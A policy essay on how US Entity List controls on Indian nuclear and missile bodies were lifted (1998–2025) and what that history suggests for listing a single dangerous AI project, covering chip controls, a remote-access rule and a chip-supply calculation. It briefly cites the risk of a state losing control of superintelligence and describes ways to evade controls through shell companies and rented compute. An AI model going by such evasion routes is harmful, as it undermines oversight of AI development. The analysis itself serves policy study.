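India published its division of civilian and military facilities in March 2006. It offered inspectors access to 14 of the 22 power reactors it was running or building, but not to its fast breeder reactors, which can produce plutonium well suited to weapons. India promised to close Cirus, the research reactor that had made the plutonium for its 1974 test, and did so in 2010. But it kept the larger Dhruva reactor, which also makes plutonium for weapons.

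The plan required an exception to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 rule against selling India reactors and fuel. Members adopted one by consensus at a special meeting in Vienna on 4–6 September 2008, according to the group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008).

The exception covers only trade with India's safeguarded civilian program. *India NSG Exemption* (2008), a summary of the decision, lists what India had done or promised:

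- It would separate its civilian plants and declare them to the International Atomic Energy Agency.
- It had finished negotiating a safeguards agreement and would sign an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access.
- It would not transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries without it.
- It had set up national export controls and matched its control lists to the group's.

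The Nuclear Suppliers Group text (2008) also refers to India's voluntary halt to testing and its readiness to work toward a treaty on weapons material. India did not have to stop producing that material in the meantime.

The hardest argument in Vienna was over what would happen if India tested again. Varadarajan (2008) reported from the meeting that Ireland and several other countries wanted an explicit link between India's promises and the exemption. India offered a statement by its foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, that repeated its policies on testing and on not using nuclear weapons first. A European diplomat called it the turning point in the talks, but Ireland's group did not consider it a substitute for conditions.

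The members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group settled on a text that did not directly mention future Indian tests, as Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) noted. They relied instead on the group's existing rules. If India tested, the members would meet and decide by consensus whether to end cooperation, according to Pacific Forum (2008), a research institute in Hawaii.

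A consensus rule makes a joint cutoff difficult. If India tested and Russia wanted to keep supplying Kudankulam, Russia could block a collective decision. Other suppliers could still stop their own sales, because each country had kept its national position. Under the Glenn Amendment, by contrast, penalties followed a test almost automatically.

Mukherjee (2008), in *Statement by Minister of External Affairs Mr. Pranab Mukherjee*, said India could now resume full civilian nuclear cooperation with the rest of the world. This proved largely true for fuel. Companies in countries such as Canada could sell India uranium for safeguarded power stations, and imports soon relieved the shortage at its reactors. But the waiver did not change the Entity List, so American companies still needed a license to sell BARC even basic equipment such as a printer.

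### The last missile and space bodies, 2011

President Obama visited India in November 2010 and agreed with Singh to remove the remaining defense and space organizations from the list. Obama also promised to support India's entry into four export-control groups: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Australia Group for chemical and biological items, and the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and dual-use goods. India would adopt their rules as it moved toward membership.

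On 25 January 2011 the bureau removed nine organizations, including DRDO's main missile laboratory and Bharat Dynamics, which manufactures the missiles. The bureau said the changes reflected India's nonproliferation record and its commitment to international export-control standards, but it did not claim that any of the nine had stopped working on missiles.

*U.S. Government removes Indian organizations from ‘Entity List’* (U.S. Embassy in New Delhi, 2011) exaggerated in claiming that the organizations now had access to "the most sophisticated technologies". American companies still needed a license to send anyone in India items controlled for missile reasons or nuclear items controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

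Burns (2011), an export lawyer, gave a more modest account in his blog post *U.S. Implemented India Export Reforms Today*. He thought the main effect was that the nine could now buy EAR99 goods without a license. This was true of the DRDO laboratories and Bharat Dynamics, but the four ISRO units had been able to do so since 2004. For them, the removal mattered only for items on the Commerce Control List that other Indian buyers could import freely.

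ISRO's suppliers probably gained more from a less noticed part of the rule, in which the bureau removed India from a group of countries subject to a broad catch-all control on rockets. Before the change, a company that knew its ordinary valve would go into ISRO's Polar Satellite Launch Vehicle needed a license, even though the valve was an EAR99 item. Afterward it needed one only if it knew the valve was for a rocket or drone meant to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, such as India's nuclear-armed Agni missile.

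The bureau also put India in a country group otherwise made up of members of the Missile Technology Control Regime. India had not yet joined the regime but had agreed to follow its rules. In the 1990s the United States had used the regime to stop Russia from selling India rocket-engine technology.

### An ally's licensing terms, 2018

By early 2018 India had joined all four groups except the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where China opposed its entry. In August the bureau moved India to Country Group A:5, which consists mostly of close American allies. It cited these memberships and India's status as a Major Defense Partner, a title the United States had created for it. India was the 37th country in the group, according to The Wire (2018).

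Companies can send many controlled goods to countries in this group under the Strategic Trade Authorization exception, without applying for a license each time. The bureau also dropped one class of national-security license requirements for India. In *Recent Rule Reduces Export License Requirements for India* (2018), the law firm Wiggin and Dana expected aerospace, defense and other high-technology manufacturers to benefit most.

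The atomic energy bodies benefited very little, because exporters cannot use most license exceptions for shipments to listed organizations. For more than six years, an American company needed a license to send even office stationery to BARC, although it could send some advanced controlled equipment to an Indian defense manufacturer without one.

### BARC, IGCAR and Indian Rare Earths, 2025

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced in New Delhi on 6 January 2025 that the United States would remove the remaining obstacles to cooperation between American companies and India's leading nuclear organizations. Biden left office two weeks later. According to ThePrint's *US lifts curbs on BARC & 2 other Indian nuclear entities* (2025), Sullivan called the move a chance "to turn the page on some of the frictions of the past".

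The rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), which took effect on 16 January, removed BARC, IGCAR and Indian Rare Earths from the list. The Wire's *US Removes Three Indian Entities Export Controls Nuclear Cooperation* (2025) noted that Indian Rare Earths, a state mining company, had become IREL (India) Limited. All three had been listed since June 1997, longer than any other Indian organization still on the list.

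Removals require a unanimous vote, so the Defense and Energy departments must have agreed. The committee that manages the list acted on information it received under the procedure for requesting removal. The bureau cited energy research, critical minerals and the wider partnership as its reasons. It made no finding that BARC had reduced its weapons work, and in the same document it reminded exporters that India openly possesses nuclear weapons.

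In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025), Alan Estevez, the under secretary of commerce, described the list as a tool for shaping behavior. He contrasted consequences for organizations that help China's military, including the Chinese AI developers added by the same rule, with incentives for those that work with the United States. That description fits India's government, which had become a partner since 1998, better than it fits BARC, which still did the work that had put it on the list.

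### Selling to a "nuclear explosives facility"

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for India De-Listing Entity List Rule* (2025), published with the rule, contains four questions and answers. In the first, a hypothetical exporter says, "I know that BARC is a nuclear explosives facility," and asks whether an order for an EAR99 item to be used for clean energy requires a license. The bureau did not dispute the description of BARC. It replied that the sale needs no license unless the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that the item is for a prohibited use.

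Until that week, every American sale to BARC needed a license because the laboratory was on the list, so officials reviewed every legal sale. Exporters now have to determine whether a sale needs a license.

The bureau advises an exporter who needs to know how BARC intends to use a pump to get a certificate from the buyer. The exporter may reasonably rely on the certificate if nothing else suggests a prohibited use. This is sensible for most customers, but a weapons laboratory that wanted to misuse the pump would have little reason to disclose that in the certificate.

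The rule is stricter. The bureau noted that information about India's nuclear activities is readily available from reputable sources, so a company would find it hard to plead ignorance. The prohibited uses also include work at plants outside safeguards. The bureau invited companies that were unsure to ask for guidance.

Whether a seller needs a license for an order from BARC depends on the item and its use. If BARC wants an EAR99 pump for crop research and certifies that use, the seller can ship it without a license. If BARC wants the same pump for the Dhruva reactor, the seller needs a license, because Dhruva is outside safeguards. If BARC orders an instrument on the Commerce Control List, the seller must check whether that instrument needs a license for India, whatever its purpose. The seller may be able to use the exception for close allies, which the bureau confirmed was available for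 sales to Indian Rare Earths on the usual conditions.

A pump bought for crop research could later end up at the Dhruva reactor, on the same Trombay site. The old license requirement would not have prevented this either, since Washington had no officials on site to check where the pump was used. But it did give them a record of what BARC was buying and a chance to set conditions.

### What is still listed

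The eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, showed one remaining entry for India's Department of Atomic Energy in July 2026. It covers:

- nuclear reactors outside international safeguards, except the first two at Kudankulam;
- fuel reprocessing and enrichment plants;
- heavy-water plants and the ammonia plants beside them.

The license terms for these facilities are the same as in October 2001, so even EAR99 goods need a license. The entry names only the two reactors it exempts, and has misspelled their name as "Kundankulam" since 2005.

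Exporters therefore have to find out for themselves which reactors are covered. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers them to a list of safeguarded Indian facilities on the International Atomic Energy Agency's website and advises them to check it regularly, because India adds to it. The 2006 division left eight power reactors outside safeguards: the two 540-megawatt units at Tarapur, four at Kaiga and two near Chennai. Dhruva and the fast breeder reactor at Kalpakkam are also outside safeguards.

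The entry covers reprocessing, enrichment and heavy-water plants whether or not inspectors visit them. BARC has come off the list, but its reprocessing and enrichment plants, which produce weapons material, are still on it.

The same distinction limits what IGCAR gained. American parts for its most important project, the Kalpakkam breeder reactor, still need a license, but the laboratory can more easily buy instruments for other research.

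The Bureau of Industry and Security says in its guidance that the listings never covered hospitals run by India's atomic energy department, which suggests that some suppliers had thought they did.

The current list has 15 other Indian entries, none for a government nuclear, missile or space body. Eight are restricted under the rules on trade with Russia and Belarus, and two are offices of the Chinese company Huawei. The United States now lists Indian firms mainly because of the customers they may be supplying.

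### Cooperation in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 the US Energy Department allowed Holtec, an American nuclear company, to share the design of a small reactor with three companies in India. One was Larsen & Toubro, whose Hazira works had been on the Entity List from 1998 to 2001. The deal did not depend on BARC's removal from the list, because Holtec needed the permission under separate rules on nuclear technology and none of the three companies was on the list by then.

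India's liability law was a bigger obstacle to building American reactors. A 2010 act let the operator of a nuclear plant seek compensation from a supplier if defective equipment caused an accident. Most other countries make the operator alone responsible, and American manufacturers did not want the risk. Obama and Prime Minister Narendra Modi agreed on an insurance pool in 2015. In 2019 the two governments agreed to build six American-designed plants in India, but construction had not begun when the list changed in 2025.

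In December 2025, India's parliament replaced the 2010 act with a new nuclear law, the SHANTI Act. An operator can now recover money from a supplier only if their contract provides for it or if someone caused the damage deliberately. The law also lets private Indian companies own and run nuclear power stations, which previously only the state could do.

The state keeps enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water production for itself, and these are also the activities still on the Entity List. The listing would not cover a private power company with a safeguarded reactor, so American suppliers could deal with it much as they do with other Indian customers. The new law probably did more for reactor sales than the January removals, but a manufacturer still has to agree on a price with an Indian buyer, and large American reactors are expensive.

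The removals seem more useful for joint research and minerals. IGCAR has long experience with sodium-cooled reactors, and IREL extracts rare earths and thorium from beach sand. Such work produces few announcements, and it is too early to judge how much it will achieve.

### Reward, strategy or precedent

American officials have mostly presented the removals as a reward for responsible conduct, and India's record partly supports this. India has no equivalent of A. Q. Khan's nuclear sales. It passed its export-control law shortly before the removals of August 2005, and it joined three export-control groups before its upgrade in 2018.

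But the removals do not match India's conduct very closely. India's record on exports was already good in 1998, when the United States put most of these organizations on the list. India also met only one of Talbott's four demands, the one on export controls. And it is hard to identify anything that BARC did between 2011 and 2025, after the missile laboratories had been removed, to earn its own removal.

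The timing fits better with a strategic explanation, that the United States wanted a strong India as a counterweight to China. Bush committed to the partnership in 2001, before India had made most of its promises, and his successors continued it while India's arsenal grew. Officials who see China as the main rival worry less about technology for India's rockets and defense industry. The rules do not give competition with China as a reason. They refer to stability, prosperity and shared interests, as government documents usually do, so the evidence for a China motive is mostly circumstantial.

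Both explanations can be partly true. India's clean export record made it possible to defend a policy that the United States wanted for other reasons. Without that record, a consensus in Vienna or a unanimous vote in Washington would have been much harder to win.

Critics see the result as a bad precedent because India stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, built nuclear weapons and eventually received most of the civilian trade that other countries had given up weapons to obtain. This criticism applies mainly to the 2008 waiver, which made an exception to a rule shared by all the major suppliers. Removing names from the Entity List broke no international rule, since the list was an American measure.

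The waiver may have made it harder to object when China built more reactors in Pakistan, although China had begun supplying Pakistan long before. Burns reported that Pakistan was threatening to enlarge its nuclear arsenal in response to the 2011 removals. But the exception has not spread as far as critics feared. Pakistan wanted similar treatment and applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016, but the group has given it neither membership nor a waiver.

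## What the case suggests for listing a single AI project

On 15 January 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it was taking BARC off the Entity List and adding ten Chinese organizations that did advanced AI research. The Bureau of Industry and Security said their research was helping to modernize China's military. The department also added an eleventh organization for developing lithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips. The government now puts AI developers on the list it used for weapons laboratories in 1998, so the Indian and Pakistani record may help in judging the narrower step of listing a single AI project because its success would be dangerous.

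*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explains why a government might want to stop a single AI project. A state that built superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could dominate its rivals, or could lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project first, through covert interference, cyberattacks or, at the extreme, strikes on data centers. Fear of sabotage should then keep every state from trying to build superintelligence. The paper calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and recommends that governments agree on clear "escalation ladders" so that each side knows which response to expect.

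A listing would presumably stand low on such a ladder, above a diplomatic protest and below sabotage, because it damages nothing and the United States can reverse it. This placement is an inference; Hendrycks and his coauthors treat chip controls mainly as a way to keep chips from terrorists and small pariah states. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a reason to want more steps short of force. It warns that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable. A listing could partly fill the gap between protest and attack only if it hurt the project enough to matter.

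### A test and a training run

India and Pakistan announced their nuclear tests, and seismologists around the world recorded the larger ones. An AI project's most dangerous step might leave no such sign. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that satellites could easily observe a giant government data center in the desert. But they are especially worried about "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. They imagine a project that runs 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, it would fit a decade of development into a year.

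An AI project could begin the work that concerned officials with chips it already had, and satellite images of the building might show no change. Officials would probably have to act on intelligence about what was happening inside, as they did when they listed BARC in 1997. Other governments could dispute their account, whereas nobody could dispute that India had tested in May 1998.

The United States has also been slow to list companies in the AI trade. In 2024, Commerce and Justice officials began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud computing company suspected of breaking export controls on AI chips. Commerce asked the chipmaker Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list the next month. But Commerce did not list Megaspeed until 23 November 2026, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

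Politics can delay a listing even after officials have approved it. The committee that manages the list approved adding DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, in 2025, according to Reuters sources cited in The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026). The Commerce Department withheld the entry while it paused listings over relations with Beijing, and DeepSeek was not among the seven companies it added in November 2026. The US published the Indian and Pakistani names more quickly in 1998, six months after India's first test that year.

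### Where the project ends

BARC had a name, a site and a parent department, but an AI project may be a team inside a company that also runs shopping websites and rents out computers. If the United States listed only the subsidiary that housed the team, the parent could keep buying chips and let the team use them over a network. If it listed the parent, it would restrict the shopping business too, much as the 1998 list restricted DRDO's food laboratory.

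The suspended Affiliates Rule would solve only part of this problem. It would extend a listing to companies at least half owned by listed organizations. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that the rule adds the owners' stakes together, so stakes of 30 percent and 20 percent would be enough. But the restriction passes only from an owner to the companies it owns, so listing a laboratory would not restrict its parent or sister companies. The rule would also not cover a supplier that the project controlled but did not own, like the private traders who buy for Pakistan's laboratories.

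The Megaspeed listings show how hard these links are to establish from outside. One of the seven companies, MSFusion in Malaysia, had said a week earlier that it had no equity links with Megaspeed, according to *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Another, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which says Apex never diverted restricted chips. The bureau cited a significant risk of diversion but described no specific violation by Apex.

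### Chips under American rules

American rules cover much more of what an AI project needs to buy than they covered of BARC's purchases. In 1998 the regulations usually didn't cover a Japanese printer with some American parts. Today the bureau claims authority over advanced AI chips made abroad with American technology, and those chips remain covered after a foreign company builds them into servers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

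Officials and critics still disagree about what a listing needs to include. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noted that Megaspeed's entry lacks the usual footnote covering foreign-made goods that contain American technology. The bureau replied that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever the chip was made.

For a Chinese project, however, a listing might add little control over chips, because exporters already need a license to send advanced chips to any company based in China. Listing a company would change how officials judged those license applications, and it could add a license requirement for ordinary goods such as office computers. India was in the same position in 1998. The country-wide policy already denied BARC a sensitive oscilloscope, and the listing mainly extended controls to ordinary goods such as a printer.

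A listing also cannot take away what a project already has. BARC had a working bomb design, and an AI project may already have thousands of chips and a trained model. The project can copy the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, without buying anything more. The bureau's November 2026 rule removed an unenforced control on exporting the weights of certain models.

Smuggling can add to the stock of chips. A senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to get advanced American chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. Another source said officials had identified dozens of Chinese companies selling restricted Nvidia chips to universities. These are allegations, and DeepSeek could not be reached for comment, but the alleged method resembles Pakistan's use of front companies. Smuggling for a large AI project should be harder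 to hide, because the project may need tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity to run them, while Asher Karni's customer wanted 200 electrical switches.

The effect of a listing also depends on who else could supply the chips. Listed Indian laboratories could buy many instruments from Germany or Japan. Production of advanced AI chips is more concentrated, and Hendrycks and colleagues call Taiwan central to it, but China is trying to make its own. After the November measures, Alibaba said it was counting on its increasingly capable in-house chips to limit the long-term damage, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*. Because Alibaba has an interest in reassuring investors, its statement is better evidence of its plans than of the chips' quality.

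### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A project that cannot buy chips may be able to rent them. In the early 2020s Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of American AI chips, and data centers there sold computing time to Chinese companies. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes this trade as apparently legal, because the Chinese customers used the chips but never received them. The Bureau of Industry and Security had long advised that providing computing power was a service outside the export regulations.

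On 19 November 2026 the bureau closed much of this route. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to companies based in Macau or a country in the bureau's Group D:5, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. Group D:5 includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule covers the chips that ordinary AI companies use, but calls them "Super Intelligence" chips because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence".

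The rule sets the limit at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of computing power. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The limit applies to one data center or to several linked to share work, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading a large job across connected sites.

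The rule still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data center in Malaysia bought chips for local banks and later rented more than the limit to a Chinese company, the bureau would treat the change of use as a transfer that needs a license. Exporters must keep records of how data centers check their customers, and must treat a data center's refusal to give enough information as a warning sign. Operators that already served such customers have 90 days to get a license, or until 17 February 2027 by a simple count. Officials judge applications case by case. Companies do not need a license for systems that only recommend products or content to shoppers and social media users, if they report the arrangement.

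Exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to anyone in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is based in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports. The bureau considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these five countries.

Lawyers doubt that the bureau has the authority for all of this. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it power over cloud computing, but the bill has not become law, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The bureau also asserts that some of the earlier rentals were already illegal. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls that claim contestable. The agencies do not seem to have agreed on the rule. BIS (2026) said when announcing it that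 the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

The rule was in force at the end of November, when Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) described its terms. The bureau was taking comments until January 2027 and could still revise the limit or the list of countries.

### What a headquarters test means for one project

The new rule depends on where a customer is based, so it works more like the country-wide denial of 1998 than like the Entity List. As with that denial, a Chinese project cannot escape the rule by registering another company in Singapore, provided the data center traces the ownership correctly. But the rule applies equally to a Chinese weather service and to a project trying to automate AI research. Neither can get out of it by behaving well, so it gives a dangerous project no particular reason to change.

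It also does nothing about a dangerous project based in, for example, France or Japan. The United States could put such a project on the Entity List, which would restrict shipments to it. It is uncertain whether listing would also stop a foreign data center from renting American chips to the project, because the new rule covers rentals only to companies from the named countries, and the bureau's older advice treated computing power as a service.

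For a project in China, officials could combine the two measures. The rule would control rented chips, and a listing would set a presumption of denial for applications for one named project, while other Chinese companies would get case-by-case review. The November rule does not prevent this, but the bureau has not announced such a policy.

The limit will also need regular revision. Ordinary desktop processors soon reached the 2,000-MTOPS threshold of 1998, and if future chips are twice as powerful as an H100, 12,000,000 units will equal only 375 of them. The rule will then cover smaller and more ordinary customers.

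### A project with 100,000 chips

A calculation using only assumed figures shows how much a listing might slow a project. The project owns 100,000 chips and plans to add another 100,000 at an even rate over the next year. After the United States lists it, the project gets only a fifth of its planned additions, through licenses, smuggling or other suppliers.

The time needed to finish a large training run depends on the chips the project already has as well as on the new ones. If it starts with *S* chips and adds *g* chips a year, then after *t* years it has done this much work, measured in chip-years (one chip running for a year):

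work = *S* × *t* + *g* × *t*² ÷ 2

The table assumes that every chip is used for the run from the day of the listing, and that deliveries continue at the same rate after the first year.

| | As planned | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Chips added in the first year | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Chips at the end of the year | 200,000 | 120,000 |
| Average number in use during the year | 150,000 | 110,000 |
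| Time to do 90,000 chip-years of work | 8.1 months | 10.0 months |
| Time to do 300,000 chip-years of work | 19.7 months | 29.0 months |

The listing blocks 80 percent of the planned purchases but reduces the computing power available in the first year by only about 27 percent. It delays the smaller run by less than two months. The larger run takes about nine months longer, because it depends more on chips the project has not yet bought. At the slower rate, the project would need five years to reach the 200,000 chips it had planned to own within one year.

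The size of the loss depends heavily on how many chips a project already has. A project with only 10,000 chips and the same plan to add 100,000 would end the year with 30,000 instead of 110,000, almost three-quarters fewer. This fits Baskaran's argument that export controls do more harm to a country still learning a technology.

If the listed project could rent 40,000 chips abroad throughout the year, its average would return to 150,000 and the listing would not reduce its computing power that year. Under the November rule, a Chinese project that avoided licensed data centers would have to spread those chips across at least 54 sites, with about 750 chips at each. The sites could not be linked to share the work, so they would suit many small jobs but not one large training run.

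The calculation leaves out software improvements and chip failures. A project short of chips might find ways to train its models with less computing power, which would make the delays shorter than those in the table. If 5 percent of the original chips failed and the listing kept the project from replacing them, the project would end the year with 115,000 chips.

Timing matters as much as the size of the effect. The government took at least 22 months to list Megaspeed after it started investigating the company. At that pace, a project that began the larger run on the day an investigation opened would finish before the listing took effect.

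### Design choices

The Indian and Pakistani record suggests some ways to design a listing aimed at one AI project. These are inferences from a different technology, and nobody has tried them together.

The trigger for listing a project should be something outsiders can check. The Glenn Amendment had such a trigger, a nuclear explosion of any size. The Entity List's standard was loose enough in 1998 to cover institutes of mathematics, and a standard such as "close to superintelligence" would be even looser. A better trigger might be a project's refusal to let inspectors into a data center above a stated size, or its use of false names to buy chips. The committee could probably act on either under its present standard, which requires "specific and articulable facts" pointing to activities contrary to American security or foreign policy.

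The trigger would deter only if the government announced it beforehand. BARC's listing in 1997 carried no such threat. But automatic penalties have their own problems, as critics of the Glenn Amendment argued. As a compromise, the trigger could require officials to decide on a listing by a deadline and publish the result. In the Megaspeed case, Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a similar bill that would require a decision on the listing within 30 days.

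The first list should be short, unlike the 1998 list, which the bureau spent the next three years cutting. For an AI project, the entry could name the developer, the companies that buy or hold its chips, and its data centers. The Entity List can include addresses with a high risk of diversion as well as organizations, and listing addresses would help if the owners kept changing company names. A parent company's unrelated businesses should stay off the list unless officials find that they supply the project.

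Published evidence would make the entry easier to defend. In October 2026, Alibaba persuaded a federal judge to block some restrictions resulting from a separate Pentagon list of companies linked to China's military, according to Reuters reporting cited by the Global Times. A short statement of risk like the one about Apex makes a similar challenge more likely, although the law behind the Entity List is different.

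The restrictions should cover the chips, servers and rented computing power the project needs, and possibly access to American AI models. Anthropic said in 2026 that DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories had illicitly extracted capabilities from its Claude models to improve their own. A project can do that without importing anything, so an entry written for goods might not cover it. Office supplies could be exempt from the first day, since officials were presuming approval for them by March 2000 in the Indian and Pakistani case.

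A rule listing an AI project needs an exception for safety work from the start. The 1998 rule had one for civil aircraft. Pakistan's safeguarded reactors were listed without one, which complicates even the supply of inspection equipment. For an AI project, the exception could cover tools for testing dangerous capabilities, fixes for security flaws, equipment that lets inspectors monitor the chips, and warnings about accidents. Officials would have to exclude tools that mainly make the model more capable, though some tools would improve both safety and capability.

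Allied participation matters more for chips than it did for printers. No other country joined the new American controls in 1998. Under the November rule, the United States relies partly on threatening countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or tighter licensing. But officials will also consider a country's own export controls and its cooperation on enforcement when they review applications. The Vanguard USA reported that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. These disclosures could expose a hidden project sooner than American shipping records would. A listing issued jointly by several governments would also be harder to dismiss as protection for American companies.

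The entry should also state how the project can get off the list. Talbott tied none of his four demands to removing a particular laboratory from the list. An AI entry could promise, for example, that officials would presume approval for a fixed number of chips after six months of successful inspections. It could also expire after a year unless a majority of the committee renewed it, so that one department could not keep it in place alone.

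Trade bargaining makes such promises harder to believe. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule in 2025 in exchange for China's suspension of new controls on rare earth minerals, and tied the latest extension of the rule's suspension to a trade truce. If Washington also trades away the listing of an AI project, or keeps it in place to gain leverage on tariffs, the project's conduct will not affect whether it is listed, and by Miller's argument the threat of listing will lose its force.

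### Objections and replies

Adding one project to the Entity List would probably only slightly strengthen China's push to replace American chips, because the existing controls already give all Chinese companies a strong reason to do so. The refusal of a Cray order led India to build a successful line of supercomputers, but they still ran on American processors more than a decade later, and India's cryogenic engine took 20 years. Alibaba is already developing its own chips, and China may need much less time than India did because it has far more industry than India had in 1998. A delay can still be valuable even if the target eventually becomes self-reliant, especially if governments use the time to agree on limits.

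A listing could also leave the United States knowing less about the project. A company that expects refusal stops applying for licenses, and a smuggler's records are harder to get than an exporter's. Approving some sales on conditions, such as regular reports on where the chips are and who uses them, would partly address this. The November rule already requires exporters to keep records of data centers' customer checks. These measures help little if the project runs Chinese-made chips at home, and refusing it American chips could lead it to do so. Officials would have to decide whether slowing the project matters more than being able to monitor it.

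The most serious objection is that a listing could intensify the race it was meant to restrain. China's commerce ministry said it would take countermeasures if the United States kept the remote-access rule, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). China has more to retaliate with than India or Pakistan did. In June 2026 it barred exports of dual-use goods to ten American organizations after the Pentagon added Chinese firms to its military list, as Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026) reports. Two of the ten, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, are rare earth companies.

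*Against racing to AGI* argues that racing and mutual deterrence both involve slowing a rival, but that under mutual deterrence one's own side slows down too. A listing restrains only the foreign project, so Beijing could reasonably see it as an attempt to win the race, whatever reason Washington gave. That objection is hard to answer unless the United States makes some commitment such as accepting the same trigger for American projects and letting outsiders check them.

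### Projects inside the United States

The Entity List cannot include an American AI project. The law behind it authorizes a list of "foreign persons", as the Bureau of Industry and Security noted when it extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule. Even that rule would exclude American companies owned by listed foreigners. A California company's sale of chips to a data center in Texas is also not an export.

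American projects can also expand abroad fairly easily. A US-based company can receive advanced chips in Malaysia or Brazil without the new license, as long as the supplier files the monthly reports. A foreign project might avoid the remote-access rule by renting computers in the United States, because the rule, as WilmerHale describes it, applies to chips going to a foreign country.

If the most dangerous project were American, Washington would need some other law to stop it, but other governments could still blacklist it. China's June order forbids anyone in any country to pass Chinese-made dual-use goods to the ten organizations it names, and Beijing could presumably add an American AI developer to that list.
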